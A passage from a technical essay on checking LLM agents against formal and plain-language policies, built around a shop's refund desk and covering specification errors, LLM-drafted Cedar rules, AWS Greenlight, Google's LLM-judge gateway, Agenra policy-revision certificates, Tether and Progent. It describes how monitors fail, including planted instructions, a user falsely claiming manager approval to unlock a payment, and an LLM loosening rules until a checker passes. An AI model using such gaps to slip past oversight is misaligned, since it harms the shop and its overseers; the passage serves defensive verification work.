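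The choice makes no difference at `pay`, because the gateway can enforce the order of the refund's stages from the desk's own records, however the conversation went. For this desk, a guard on `file`, `edit_amount` and `pay` covers the calls that can cost the shop money, and it can work without an LLM. A tracker would be worth adding if agents often abandoned refunds halfway or forgot duties that come after the payment, such as confirming with the bank before telling the customer that the money has arrived. A phone company's troubleshooting desk has more reason to use a tracker, because much of its procedure happens before any write or involves no write at all.

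## Whether the specification says what its authors meant

A monitor, a bounded search and a proof all take the rules as given. If the refund table doesn't state what the shop's owner meant, all three will check the agent against the wrong rules, even if they work correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that its own proposal has this limit, because enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended. The paper calls verifying this an open research problem.

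### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example at the refund desk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | Nothing limits an order to one refund | The Clerk files a second $40 refund for the same kettle, a busy Supervisor approves it, and the customer receives $80 |
| A rule that permits too much | "No approval is needed if the item is broken or late and costs under $50" | On one reading, a broken $900 television needs no approval |
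| Rules that conflict | "Refund only the card used for the purchase" and "Never send money to an expired card" | A customer whose card has expired cannot get a refund |
| Rules so tight that nothing useful passes | Approval requires a receipt that the bank issues only after payment | Nobody can ever approve a refund |

The rule allows the television because of how its conditions are grouped. The owner probably meant (broken ∨ late) ∧ price < 50, but most programming languages group "and" before "or", so a literal translation gives broken ∨ (late ∧ price < 50). AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists "A or B and C" among the common mistakes and tells authors to add brackets.

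A program can find the conflict and the impossible approval from the rules alone. It can search for a case in which two rules leave no permitted call, or for a workflow that never reaches a useful end, which Agenra reports as VACUOUS. To find the other two errors, someone has to compare the rules with a separate statement of what the shop wants. For example, a table with no limit on refunds per order is consistent, and the proof that no refund exceeds its approved sum still succeeds for each refund separately.

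### The missing rule in Agenra's report policy

Shivakumar and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own main example, the delivery of a report's public part to Alice. Their original policy required the message to carry the label Public, the address to come from the right directory, and the agent to make no more than one attempt. An agent could meet all three requirements by sending Alice unrelated public text, such as an old press release. The label records how sensitive a text is, and nothing in the policy required the text to come from the report. Sending the wrong text also uses up the only permitted attempt, so the agent cannot send the report's public part afterwards.

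They repaired the policy with an origin rule, which requires the message body to be output from Sanitize, the tool that removes the report's private fields. The monitor records which call produced each value, so identical text from another tool does not satisfy the rule.

The rule left a gap because it checks only one step back. An agent can run Sanitize on text from some other source, and the output satisfies the rule because Sanitize produced it. A second origin rule closes this gap by requiring Sanitize's input to come from Read, the tool that fetches the report. With both rules, the monitor rejected the decoy and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps. The paper's reported results use the policy without this second rule.

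Both incomplete policies let the real report through, and the Lean proofs about the monitor hold whichever version it enforces. The gaps become visible only when someone asks whether Alice should have received a particular text. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, but Shivakumar and colleagues note that an independent test of the task's outcome may reveal such a gap.

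### Drafting rules from plain language

Most company policies begin as prose for human staff, and LLMs can now do much of the work of translating them into formal rules. AWS offers a service that drafts Cedar rules from an English description, validates them against the tools' descriptions and checks them with automated reasoning, which is software that uses logic to work out what follows from a set of rules. The service helps only if the English description is complete. One of the bad examples in AWS's guide lets certain users "update coverage". The improved version adds that the insurance policy must be active and the coverage must be for liability or collision. Even a flawless translation of the first version would let those users change a cancelled insurance policy.

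Mondl and colleagues translate whole documents. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A program reads the tools' descriptions and generates a schema, a list of the actions and arguments that Cedar rules may mention.
2. An LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema, the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions and the policy documents, and drafts a set of rules.
3. A "hard critic" made of ordinary code checks the syntax and the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or can never apply. It returns any errors to the LLM, which has up to three retries.
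4. A "soft critic", which consists of two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a list of criteria.
5. The loop repeats with this feedback until the rules are good enough, and a policy engine outside the agent then enforces them.

The hard critic is dependable, but it checks only the rules themselves. For example, it prevents the LLM from inventing a tool that does not exist. Only the soft critic checks whether the rules match the text, and it relies on another model's judgment.

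An earlier team had GPT-5.2 draft the 88-rule medical-records policy used in the evaluation, then expanded it by analysing possible hazards. Among the replayed runs where that team's hand-written safeguards had already been active and the agent tried to change a record, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of 86 on ordinary tasks and all 32 on tasks designed to provoke violations. These results don't show that the rules can distinguish between the two groups. The evaluation measured how much the rules blocked, which both correct rules and overly strict ones can increase.

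Some of the earlier safeguards enforced details that were missing from the 88 rules, so Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy those constraints from the safeguards' code. The copied rules account for 917 of the 2,758 denials by individual rules in the published counts. A company that formalised only its policy document would have missed these requirements, because they existed only in its software.

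*interwhen* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an LLM turns each rule into a small checking function and decides which tool call should trigger it. One example compares an order's payment source with the proposed refund target before the agent can cancel the order. For a stronger check on the code, the LLM can first write a formal specification of the rule, then write the function in Lean with a proof that the two agree. The proof rules out mismatches between the specification and the code, but not mistakes in translating the English rule into the specification. If the LLM reads "original payment method" as "any card on file", it can write a specification that allows refunds to any card on file and prove that the code matches it.

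### Comparing two readings with a solver

One way to test the translation of a procedure into a specification is to translate it twice and look for a disagreement. *MANTRA* represents a procedure both as a world model, which gives each tool's preconditions and effects, and as a list of checks on the trace. One check requires an agent to look at the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker. The solver Z3 then searches for a run, up to a fixed length, on which the two versions disagree.

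The obvious query is:

Checks ∧ ¬World

MANTRA uses a targeted query, and any solution to it is a concrete trace that shows the conflict. Searching for any run that passes every check but breaks the world model would be too coarse, because a run can break the world model in ways unrelated to the conflict. At the refund desk, for instance, the solver might return a run in which the recorded amount changes without any call.

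Suppose the shop's world model allows `pay` only in the state Approved, while its list of checks requires only that `pay` come after `review`. The solver could return the run `file`, `review`, `pay`. The Supervisor can see that this run is wrong and that the check is too weak. If both the model and the checks had left out approval, the solver would have found no disagreement. Two readings by the same LLM may well contain the same mistake, and neither will include a requirement that the source document omits.

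Solvers can also check an agent's plan against the rules before the agent carries it out. In *Soteria* (2026), an LLM writes the plan and Dafny checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run of it obeys the policy. For each call, Dafny has to prove:

Σ(s) ∧ g → P(v)

Here Σ(s) is what the plan guarantees at that point, g is the condition for taking this branch, and P(v) is the tool's precondition for the arguments v. A plan fails if it pays a refund without first testing that the refund is Approved. The solver moves the check to an earlier point, but the check still covers only the written rules, so a plan that refunds the same order twice passes if neither the preconditions nor the policy forbids it.

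### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026, uses an LLM to draft rules and automated reasoning to check them. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the LLM works from source material that a team chooses, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent and denies access by default.

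The search for access paths goes further than a test for contradictions. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, says it covers combinations of access that together allow an unintended action. Suppose one rule lets the Clerk save refund records to a shared folder and another lets the Clerk email files from that folder to a supplier. Each rule looks harmless, but together they let customers' bank details leave the shop. The analysis can report this path because the team has separately stated which access it approves, but it would have nothing to compare the path with if the team had never mentioned bank details.

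ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying at the launch that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is defensible, provided that every call passes through the enforcement point and the facts used to check it are right. But logic cannot prove that an LLM has understood an English sentence as its author meant it, so misinterpretation is still possible.

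His colleague Bice is more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, where he limits the proof to the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. His example is a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Before a program can check this rule, someone has to decide whether a passenger counts as stranded if the airline rebooks them for the next morning without offering a hotel.

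DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight presents its proposals in plain language and creates the formal versions in the background, where developers can inspect them. The person who knows the refund procedure can therefore take part in the review. But if that person approves only the plain-language version, the formal version may not have been checked against it.

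ITWeb also reports that Greenlight infers rules from agents' past behaviour, to catch details nobody wrote down. Such behaviour is weak evidence of what a company wants. If the shop's Clerk had often changed refunds after approval, `edit_amount` would look like a normal step at that stage in the logs. A Supervisor would have to recognise the proposed rule as a mistake.

### Google's semantic governance policies

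Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, avoid the translation step. Google Cloud says that administrators write constraints in English and an LLM judge applies them as written. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway sends the judge the call, the constraints and the conversation. The judge checks whether the call obeys the constraints and whether it matches the user's request. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and returns a denial with a reason. For example, if a constraint forbade automated refunds above $75, the judge would deny a refund of $89.

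Checking an agent's actions against the user's request can catch ones that no written rule mentions. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent that reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because an LLM produces them. She recommends a trial in dry run mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything, and keeping other controls in place. The judge uses only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so operators have to add any other fact a rule needs, such as a release date, to the agent's instructions. It does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends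 piece by piece.

Google Cloud's advice on writing constraints gives the example of a constraint that forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The judge denies the call when a user simply asks the agent to start the campaign, but allows it when the user writes that their manager has reviewed the plan and approved a $50,000 budget. Google presents this as the system working correctly, but the only evidence of approval in the conversation is the user's own claim. At the refund desk, the same standard would let anyone unlock a payment by saying that the Supervisor had agreed.

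Plain-language constraints can also conflict, and Google Cloud tells authors to avoid setting different dollar limits at different levels. Besides the constraint against refunds above $75, its documentation gives one that accepts refunds "only where the amount is $80 or less". Read strictly, the two are compatible, and a shop that used both would refuse a $78 refund. A manager who read the second constraint as a promise to pay anything up to $80 would expect that refund to be approved. An author writing in a formal language has to choose one of these readings, but with plain-language constraints the judge chooses each time.

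### Written rules and a model's judgement

With a formal rule, the same call and the same records always produce the same verdict. An auditor can reproduce a decision, and once the shop corrects a mistake in the rule, it stays corrected. But until then, the mistake recurs every time the rule applies. If the rule lets `pay` skip approval for broken televisions, it will do so for every broken television, and a dishonest customer who notices can keep exploiting the gap.

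A judge's mistakes are less predictable. Garman's calculation about agents also applies to judges. If each decision independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A desk that handles thousands of refunds should therefore expect some errors even from a very good judge. An attacker can also reword a request and try again.

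A judge is most useful when the relevant fact is in the conversation. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle works but is the wrong colour, and the agent files the refund with the reason "broken". A formal rule that accepts "broken" as a reason will allow the call because it checks only the reason field. A judge that reads the conversation can detect the mismatch.

How the operator sets up the judge also matters. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has its verifier mark each requirement as met or not met before giving a verdict, and explain any denial based on the conversation. This list makes mistakes easier for staff to find, but it did not make the judge reliable under pressure, since some of the lying customers in Kang and colleagues' airline test still got what they asked for.

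For payments, it is better to use formal rules for everything the shop has on record, such as the amount, the stage and the approval, and to let a judge only add denials. Such a judge cannot permit a call that the rules forbid, whatever a customer tells it. If it makes a mistake, it either wrongly denies a call, which staff can review, or misses a problem that the formal rules would have missed anyway. This is consistent with Google's advice to use its policies alongside access controls. The judge or a human must still assess some conditions, such as whether the customer's complaint is genuine.

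### Testing a specification against intent

Since no formal statement of the owner's intention exists apart from the rules, testers have to look for indirect signs of a mismatch.

Developers can plant an error and see whether any check detects it. A developer might change `pay` in a test copy of the refund desk so that it sends the money to an arbitrary account. The payment is still within the approved amount, so the shop's rule holds and every obligation for `pay` passes. The developer learns that no rule mentions the recipient. This method works well for errors that somebody thinks to plant, but a developer who forgot a rule is likely to forget the corresponding error too. One of Moon and Varshney's specifications passed an automatic test for undetected mistakes even though it left out the document reads it was supposed to restrict.

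Useful-completion queries look for rules that are too strict. The shop lists the kinds of refund it wants to pay, such as a full refund, a partial refund and a refund to someone whose card has expired, and uses a search to check whether each can reach Paid. The expired-card query would fail under the two card rules in the table of errors. Each kind needs its own query because a single successful refund of another kind would hide the problem. These queries cannot detect a rule that permits too much, and they would all pass if the shop deleted every restriction.

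Human review of examples can reveal an intention that nobody has written down. A Supervisor who sees two payments for one kettle will probably object at once, even if they would never have thought to write a rule about it. But what they notice depends on which examples they see. A list of calls that a new rule would block, as in Greenlight's preview, helps them find where the rules are too strict. They need to see allowed calls to find where the rules are too permissive. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes logs that record both allowed and blocked calls, with a reason for each verdict. Recorded calls come only from past tasks, so they don't include attacks that nobody has tried.

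Reviewers can compare the rules directly with the source text. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces this feature for a related product, which checks a model's answers instead of its tool calls. Reviewers can follow references from the generated rules to the original document and spot rules that misstate the source. To find a missing rule, they have to work in the other direction and look for a rule that enforces each sentence in the document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a way to improve a policy using tests that customers write in ordinary language, so the person who knows the procedure can write them without learning logic.

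Two reviewers may also disagree about the same run. The owner might accept a second $40 refund on order 12 because the customer bought two kettles, while the Supervisor assumes a limit of one refund per order. They have to agree on a rule, perhaps that total refunds may not exceed the price of the order, before a developer can encode it.

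## What a change to the policy, the tools or the model does to earlier checks

A workflow that has passed its checks soon changes, because the shop rewrites its refund rules, a programmer patches the payment tool, or the model's supplier releases a new version. After each change, a developer has to check safety (forbidden runs are still impossible) and preservation (legitimate work that used to go through still does). Both checks are needed because a change can pass either one and fail the other.

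### Three repairs to the refund table

The original refund table lets the Clerk raise an approved refund from $40 to $50 and then pay it. The same row of the table also permits harmless work. Suppose the Supervisor approves $40, the customer then accepts a $5 voucher, and the Clerk lowers the refund to $35 and pays it. Three possible repairs treat this case differently:

| Repair | What to recheck | Approve $40, lower to $35, pay |
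|---|---|---|
| Bar `edit_amount` once a refund is Approved | That the gateway refuses every edit in Approved | Fails, because the gateway denies the edit |
| Let an edit send an Approved refund back to Reviewed | That every edit in Approved leads to Reviewed | Fails at `pay`, but succeeds if the Supervisor approves again |
| Allow only reductions in Approved | That the gateway accepts reductions and refuses increases | Succeeds and pays $35 |

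All three repairs prevent the overpayment. The proof uses the invariant that the recorded amount of an Approved refund never exceeds the approved sum. The developer has to recheck that `edit_amount` preserves this invariant, but the checks on the other five calls remain valid because the repairs don't change those calls.

Forbidding edits is the simplest fix, but then the desk can't take the voucher into account. Only the `pay` call moves a refund out of Approved, so the Clerk must either send the full $40 or leave the customer waiting.

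Sending the refund back to Reviewed keeps the work possible but requires a second approval. It also lets the Supervisor reject a refund that they had already approved, which the old table did not allow. Meanwhile, the old approved sum of $40 stays on record, which adds new combinations of state and amounts to the model. Reaching every combination now takes up to five calls (file, review, approve, lower the amount, reject), so a search with k = 4 no longer covers the whole model. If the edit also clears the approved sum, the extra combinations disappear and four calls are enough again.

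The effect of the third repair depends on how its rule defines a "reduction". If it means an amount no higher than the current one, a Clerk who types $3.50 instead of $35 cannot correct the mistake. If it means an amount no higher than the approved sum, the Clerk can correct it, and the proof still succeeds. Under either definition, an agent that follows a planted instruction could cut a refund to $1 and pay it, because the shop's rule forbids only overpayment. The first two repairs prevent this because the Supervisor always approves the final amount.

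Before the shop switches to the new table, it has to check the refunds already in the database, because the proof applies only if the invariant is true at the start. If the Clerk raised a refund to $50 yesterday and the new table takes effect today, the refund is still Approved and `pay` will send $50 under any of the three repairs.

### A wider permission can block old work

It is no surprise that a stricter rule can block legitimate work. A more generous rule can do so too if permissions run out with use. Shivakumar and colleagues, who built Agenra, illustrate this with an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its first permission covers one deletion of B and its second covers one deletion of A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object:

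| Deletions, in order | Original permissions | First permission widened to A or B | Another permission for A added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed | B denied | Allowed |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A | Second deletion denied | Allowed | Allowed |

This happens because, before each tool call runs, Agenra deducts one use from the first permission in the list that matches the call and has uses left. Under the original list, deleting A uses the second permission and leaves the first for B. Under the widened list, deleting A uses the first permission, so nothing is left for B and a legitimate sequence is blocked. The second permission is still available for a second deletion of A, so a forbidden sequence is allowed.

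A better rule for choosing which permission to count a use against would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission covers a single use of A or B, and another covers a single use of A or C. The agent uses A first. If the monitor counts this against the first permission, a later request for B fails, and if it counts it against the second, a later request for C fails. Either request would have succeeded under the other choice, but the monitor has to choose before the agent makes the request.

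Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, found this problem in music players that enforced licences such as "play one of these songs once". They showed that every method that decides as the actions occur will refuse some actions under a more flexible licence that it allows under a stricter one. Their remedies include letting the player change its earlier decisions about which right it used, and restricting licences to a class in which the problem never arises. Shivakumar and colleagues instead keep the charging rule and the overlapping permissions, and check each revision.

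They also recreated one of the music licences. It allows one play of song a, b or c, and one play of song d by a certain date, and the player uses the dated right first whenever it can. Extending the dated right to cover both a and d raises the number of permitted sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15. However, one of the original 11, a followed by d, is no longer permitted, because playing a now uses up the right that d needs.

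Comparing the old and new policies one request at a time misses such losses, though it works well for policies without quotas. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that translates two sets of Cedar rules into formulas and uses a solver to classify the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In its example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a rule that forbids access to private photos now also locks out their owners. But such a comparison would classify the widened deletion policy as equivalent to the original, because both policies, taken one request at a time, allow only a deletion of A and a deletion of B.

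### Matching the old counters with the new

Agenra compares whole sequences. A revision preserves old work if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

P is the old set of permissions and P′ is the new one. Adm is the set of call sequences, including the calls' results, that the monitor admits. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In Agenra, P consists of two lists, because each call needs permission from both the user and the application.

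A security repair cannot pass this test if the comparison includes the calls it is meant to stop. The old rules allowed the sequence of calls that led to the refund desk's overpayment, and the repair must block that sequence. The developer can either leave the unwanted calls out of the comparison, or list the runs that should still be allowed, such as the refund with the voucher, and replay each one against the new rules.

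Checking every sequence one by one could take forever, so Shivakumar and colleagues use a simulation, which reduces the work to single calls in the same way that an inductive invariant does. Imagine the old and new permissions side by side, each with counters for the uses spent so far. A simulation is a relation R between old counters and new counters. It must include the starting pair, in which every counter is zero, and it must satisfy:

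R(u, u′) ∧ Old(u, c, v) → ∃v′: New(u′, c, v′) ∧ R(v, v′)

Here u and u′ are the old and new counters, and c is a call. Old(u, c, v) means that the old permissions allow c and change the counters from u to v, and New means the same for the new permissions. In words, whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones allow it too, and the resulting counters are again related. By induction, the new permissions then allow every sequence of calls that the old ones did.

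If a developer raises a quota from five messages to ten, R can pair states that have equal message counts. Whenever the old permissions allow another message, the count is below five, so the new permissions allow it too, and both counts go up by one. No such relation exists for the widened deletion policy. After A is deleted, the old counters are (0, 1) and the new ones are (1, 0). The old permissions then allow B to be deleted but the new ones do not, so no valid R can contain the starting pair.

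For three kinds of edit, a simulation always exists, so Agenra can certify them from their structure:

- **A higher quota.** Each new permission always has at least as many uses left as its old counterpart. The new list may charge an earlier permission than the old list does, but only if the old list has already used that permission up, so the new one still has no fewer uses left afterwards.
- **A new permission at the end of the list.** The monitor reaches it only when every earlier permission has failed to match or run out.
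- **A swap of two neighbouring permissions that no call could match both of.** The order of such permissions never affects which one the monitor charges.

For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. Lean also checks the structural certificates, so a mistake in the Python program that proposes them cannot produce a false certificate. A certificate covers addresses that the agent discovers during the task and any message text that the permissions do not inspect. A failed check does not prove that any work has been lost. The developer can then fall back on Agenra's bounded search.

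### What the certificates caught

Shivakumar and colleagues first tested small changes to the deletion policy against six legitimate workflows: deleting A, deleting B, and deleting both in either order, as a single batch or as separate calls. The forbidden runs were deleting the same object twice and deleting a third object, C. Five of the changes were:

| Change | Each old call still permitted by itself | Workflows kept | Certified | Forbidden run possible |
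|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission from B to A or B | Yes | 4 of 6 | No | Yes |
| Add another permission for A | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the quota for B | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the permission for A | No | 1 of 6 | No | No |
| Reverse the two permissions | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes | No |

Two of the three certified changes in the table let the agent delete something twice. The certificate covers only preservation, so the developer has to check safety separately. Testing a single workflow is not enough either, because deleting B and then A still works after the harmful widening.

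The main experiment used 51 revisions of small policies, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every admitted sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all old work and 30 lost some. Agenra certified all 21, of which 16 had structural certificates and five needed a simulation. It certified none of the other 30, and the researchers confirmed each lost workflow by replaying it. Two of the five revisions that needed a simulation widened a permission, which kept all old work but violated the safety rules. In a separate timing test, the check typically took about a tenth of a second.

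The researchers also made 67 systematic changes to policies and ran the bounded search on each. Seven changes produced policies that Agenra could not parse. Of the rest, five allowed a forbidden run, 22 lost a useful result, two did both and 31 left the search's verdicts unchanged. The changes therefore lost useful results much more often than they allowed forbidden runs, although these artificial changes may not resemble those developers make. The search checks only whether at least one forbidden run and at least one useful run exist, so some of the 31 may still have lost particular workflows.

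One revision came from a real application, the open-source app builder Dyad. Dyad's *Basic Agent free quota increased to 10 messages* announces a rise from five free messages to ten, and its *More free Basic Agent messages, build verification in Agent mode* announces another, to 20 messages a day. Agenra certified the rise to ten. With two chats to choose from, all 63 sequences of up to five messages are among the 2,047 sequences of up to ten. But Dyad gives back a use when a message fails and resets the count after a set time, and Agenra's model leaves out both rules. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one period.

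Raising a quota can be harmless or dangerous in Agenra's report task, in which the agent sends Alice the public part of a confidential report. Raising the quota for looking up Alice's address from one to two lets the agent check that the address is still right. Raising the quota for sending also preserves all old work, but it allows a second message if the reviewer approves it, and the task was to send the report at most once.

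These results assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, that the task starts afresh under the new policy, and that the tools and reviewers respond identically under both policies. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the 51 revisions themselves, so the perfect score shows that the method works on the kinds of edit they thought of. They say it is an open question how often real maintenance produces revisions that the checks can certify.

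### Edits that are safe by construction

Some policy languages guarantee in advance that certain edits cannot weaken a rule. Sistla and colleagues proved four laws of this kind in Lean for Tether, their monitor for command-line agents:

- **An added permissive rule cannot override a denial.** If any of the policy's rules denies an action, the action stays forbidden however many permissive rules a developer adds.
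- **Nothing can bypass a required policy.** One policy can require another, and whatever the required policy denies, the combined policy also denies.
- **Order doesn't matter.** Rearranging the rules never changes a decision. In Agenra, by contrast, the order of overlapping permissions determines which one the monitor charges.
- **A denied action changes nothing in the security state.** It cannot alter a file's label or the agent's privileges, for example.

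The law about required policies is especially useful when several teams at a company edit the rules. A security team could write a policy that keeps secret data inside the company and prove that it works. Any policy that requires it can only further restrict the actions allowed in each situation, so the proof still holds, whatever the other teams write.

The law about permissive rules covers only denials that are written as rules. When no rule matches an action, Tether applies a default, which a new rule can override. The refund desk relies on this default to stop a Clerk from approving refunds, because no row in its table forbids it. Adding a row that allowed it would let the Clerk approve them. For the law to apply, the shop would have to write the prohibition as its own rule or put it in a required policy.

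None of these laws ensures that an agent can still do legitimate work. An extra required policy may block a task that used to succeed. Even a looser policy can block one in Tether, though for a different reason than in Agenra. Suppose an agent habitually tries to read a sensitive file before it uploads a public report. The old policy denies the read and allows the upload. A new policy allows the read, which raises the label on everything the agent has seen, so the monitor then denies the upload. When Sistla and colleagues developed their own policy, they proved the safety invariants again in Lean after each revision and replayed recorded runs to look for harmless actions that the new version blocked.

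*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) automates the safety half of this process while an agent is running. An LLM proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more about its task, and a solver determines whether each change narrows or expands the set of permitted calls. Progent applies a change automatically if it narrows the set, but requires approval if it expands the set. For instance, once the agent has learned the user's name on a messaging service, the LLM can narrow "send a message to anyone" to "send a message to alice". If a planted instruction causes the LLM to propose allowing an email to the attacker, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of updates needed approval.

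Shi and colleagues call narrowing a policy safe because it only removes permissions. This is true for security, but a narrower policy can still stop the agent from finishing its task. For example, a ban on editing approved refunds narrows the policy, so it would pass Progent's test and take effect without anyone reviewing what it means for the customer with the voucher.

### Policy edits, tool patches and model updates

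The work that a patch requires depends on what it changes.

A policy edit requires new certificates, because the old ones apply to the old rules, but much of the earlier work can often be reused. VeriSol's scheme has one triple for each transition, so changing one row of a table affects only the triples for that row. The invariant needs more care, because other facts may have depended on one that no longer holds. A computer can repeat the whole check after every change. Microsoft Research reports that the Azure Blockchain team built VeriSol into its continuous integration pipeline, which automatically tests each new version of the code.

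Edits in the middle of a task are harder to handle because Agenra's certificates assume a fresh start. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) deals with users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Its monitor cancels only the permissions that the change affects and asks the user for any missing approval. The second refund repair works the same way, so an edit cancels the approval of that refund but not the review of its paperwork.

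A change to a tool's code invalidates the proofs about that tool even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a programmer makes `pay` retry automatically when the bank does not reply. The refund table is unchanged and the gateway still receives a single call, but the tool may now send the money twice. The developer has to recheck every obligation for `pay`. Obligations for the other tools remain valid as long as the patch does not change data they rely on. The developer also has to check the tool's declared effects. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool, they declared fewer deletions than the tool performed, and their monitor allowed the undeclared deletion.

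Human approvals can also become outdated when code changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories about products whose actions had lasting effects beyond what an approval or policy covered. In five of them, the approval still applied after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry. A gateway can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the tool's code with each approval and certificate, and refusing to run the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches.

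A proof that uses the unconstrained agent model still holds after a model update, because it already covers every call any model could propose. But the new model may complete more or fewer tasks. In Agenra's trials on GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort completed 27 of 27 runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking off completed 18 of 27. Each model's score was the same with Agenra, with a hand-written guard and with no guard, so the guards do not explain the difference.

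*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared successive versions of models on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise overall accuracy even though the new version fails some questions the old one answered correctly. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these would be. A shop that switches models should therefore replay its recorded refund cases and check each one that used to succeed, as well as the overall success rate.

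Checks that depend on a model's behaviour need more than a replay of old cases. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded from approved runs. A new model may reason differently, so the old baseline could produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of security. The paper requires the operator to suspend the agent until a new baseline has been recorded and tested. Proofs such as Lean4Agent's, which assume the model will carry out each step properly, have the same problem.

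A model change also affects LLM judges. If a shop uses an LLM to decide whether a refund is justified, replacing that LLM changes the rules in practice, even if their wording stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often a new version, given the same instructions, got a case wrong that its predecessor had got right. The task was grading search results, which is closer to a judge's work than to an agent's. The rate was 22.6% for the change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 and 2.3% for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator can't tell in advance whether an update will cause many such errors or few, so a new judge should first run alongside the old one, with no power to allow or deny anything.

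### Changing the policy to fit the code

When a check finds that code and policy disagree, either one may be wrong. VeriSol uses the policy as the specification, but only as a starting assumption. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Smart Contracts for Azure Blockchain*, the fix may be a change to either the policy or the contract, depending on what the application's author says was intended.

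The refund table shows why this decision matters. Suppose the programmer had sensibly written `edit_amount` to refuse all edits to approved refunds, but the table still permitted them. A test checking that permitted edits succeed would report a mismatch. If the shop treated the table as correct, it would remove the refusal from the code and create the overpayment fault. If it treated the code as correct, it would bar such edits in the table and need to find another way to handle the voucher.

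Changing the policy also has wider consequences than changing the code. Every proof, search and monitor that used the old policy needs checking against the new one, and staff may have relied on the old wording. People may also be tempted to loosen a rule just to make a failing check pass. This risk grows when an LLM proposes the repairs and keeps trying until the checker accepts one. A shop could let the LLM revise the tools' code as often as it likes, provided the checks run each time, but require the Supervisor to approve any change to the refund table.

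## How shells, scripts and new tools change what can be checked

The refund desk is easy to check because its agent can make only six calls, and the table gives the effect of each one. A bounded search has 12 choices at each step, and an inductive proof examines each call once. Both methods rely on typed calls, each with a fixed name, arguments of known kinds and a documented effect.

Suppose the shop adds a seventh tool, `run_command`, which runs any command on the desk's computer, so that the agent can compile monthly reports. The proof about overpayments would no longer hold, because a command that edits the database can break its invariant. A bounded search would have to try every possible text as an argument, and its limit of five calls would no longer limit the number of actions, because one script can do the work of hundreds of calls. A monitor can read the command before it runs,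 but the command may just name a script whose contents changed a minute ago. Commands can also create files and processes freely, which is the condition that makes it undecidable in general whether rights can leak.

The list of calls can become incomplete in other ways. An operator may add a tool halfway through a task, or a supplier may redefine an approved one. Sometimes nobody knows the task in advance, for example when a user asks an agent to do whatever a web page lists.

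### Narrowing the tools

The simplest response is to withhold such a broad tool from the agent. When Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on the Toolathlon benchmark, they removed the general Python tool from every agent, including the unguarded ones. They kept the terminal but required each Sapien policy to specify which terminal commands were allowed, for example only the text-search program grep.

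Losing Python affected a handful of tasks in which an agent would otherwise have used it for calculations. The unguarded agents lost Python too, so the small drop in completed tasks under Sapien does not include the effect of losing it.

A list of permitted commands leaves gaps. A search program can read every file on a disk, including secret ones, and some standard commands exist to run other commands. A policy therefore has to restrict each command's arguments as well as its name.

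The refund desk could replace `run_command` with `monthly_report(month)`, which reads the refund totals and writes one file. Somebody would have to write and maintain that tool, and the agent could not produce a report that nobody had planned. These drawbacks are minor for a desk that does the same few jobs every day. Such a narrow tool would not suit a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs.

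### Writing part of the policy later

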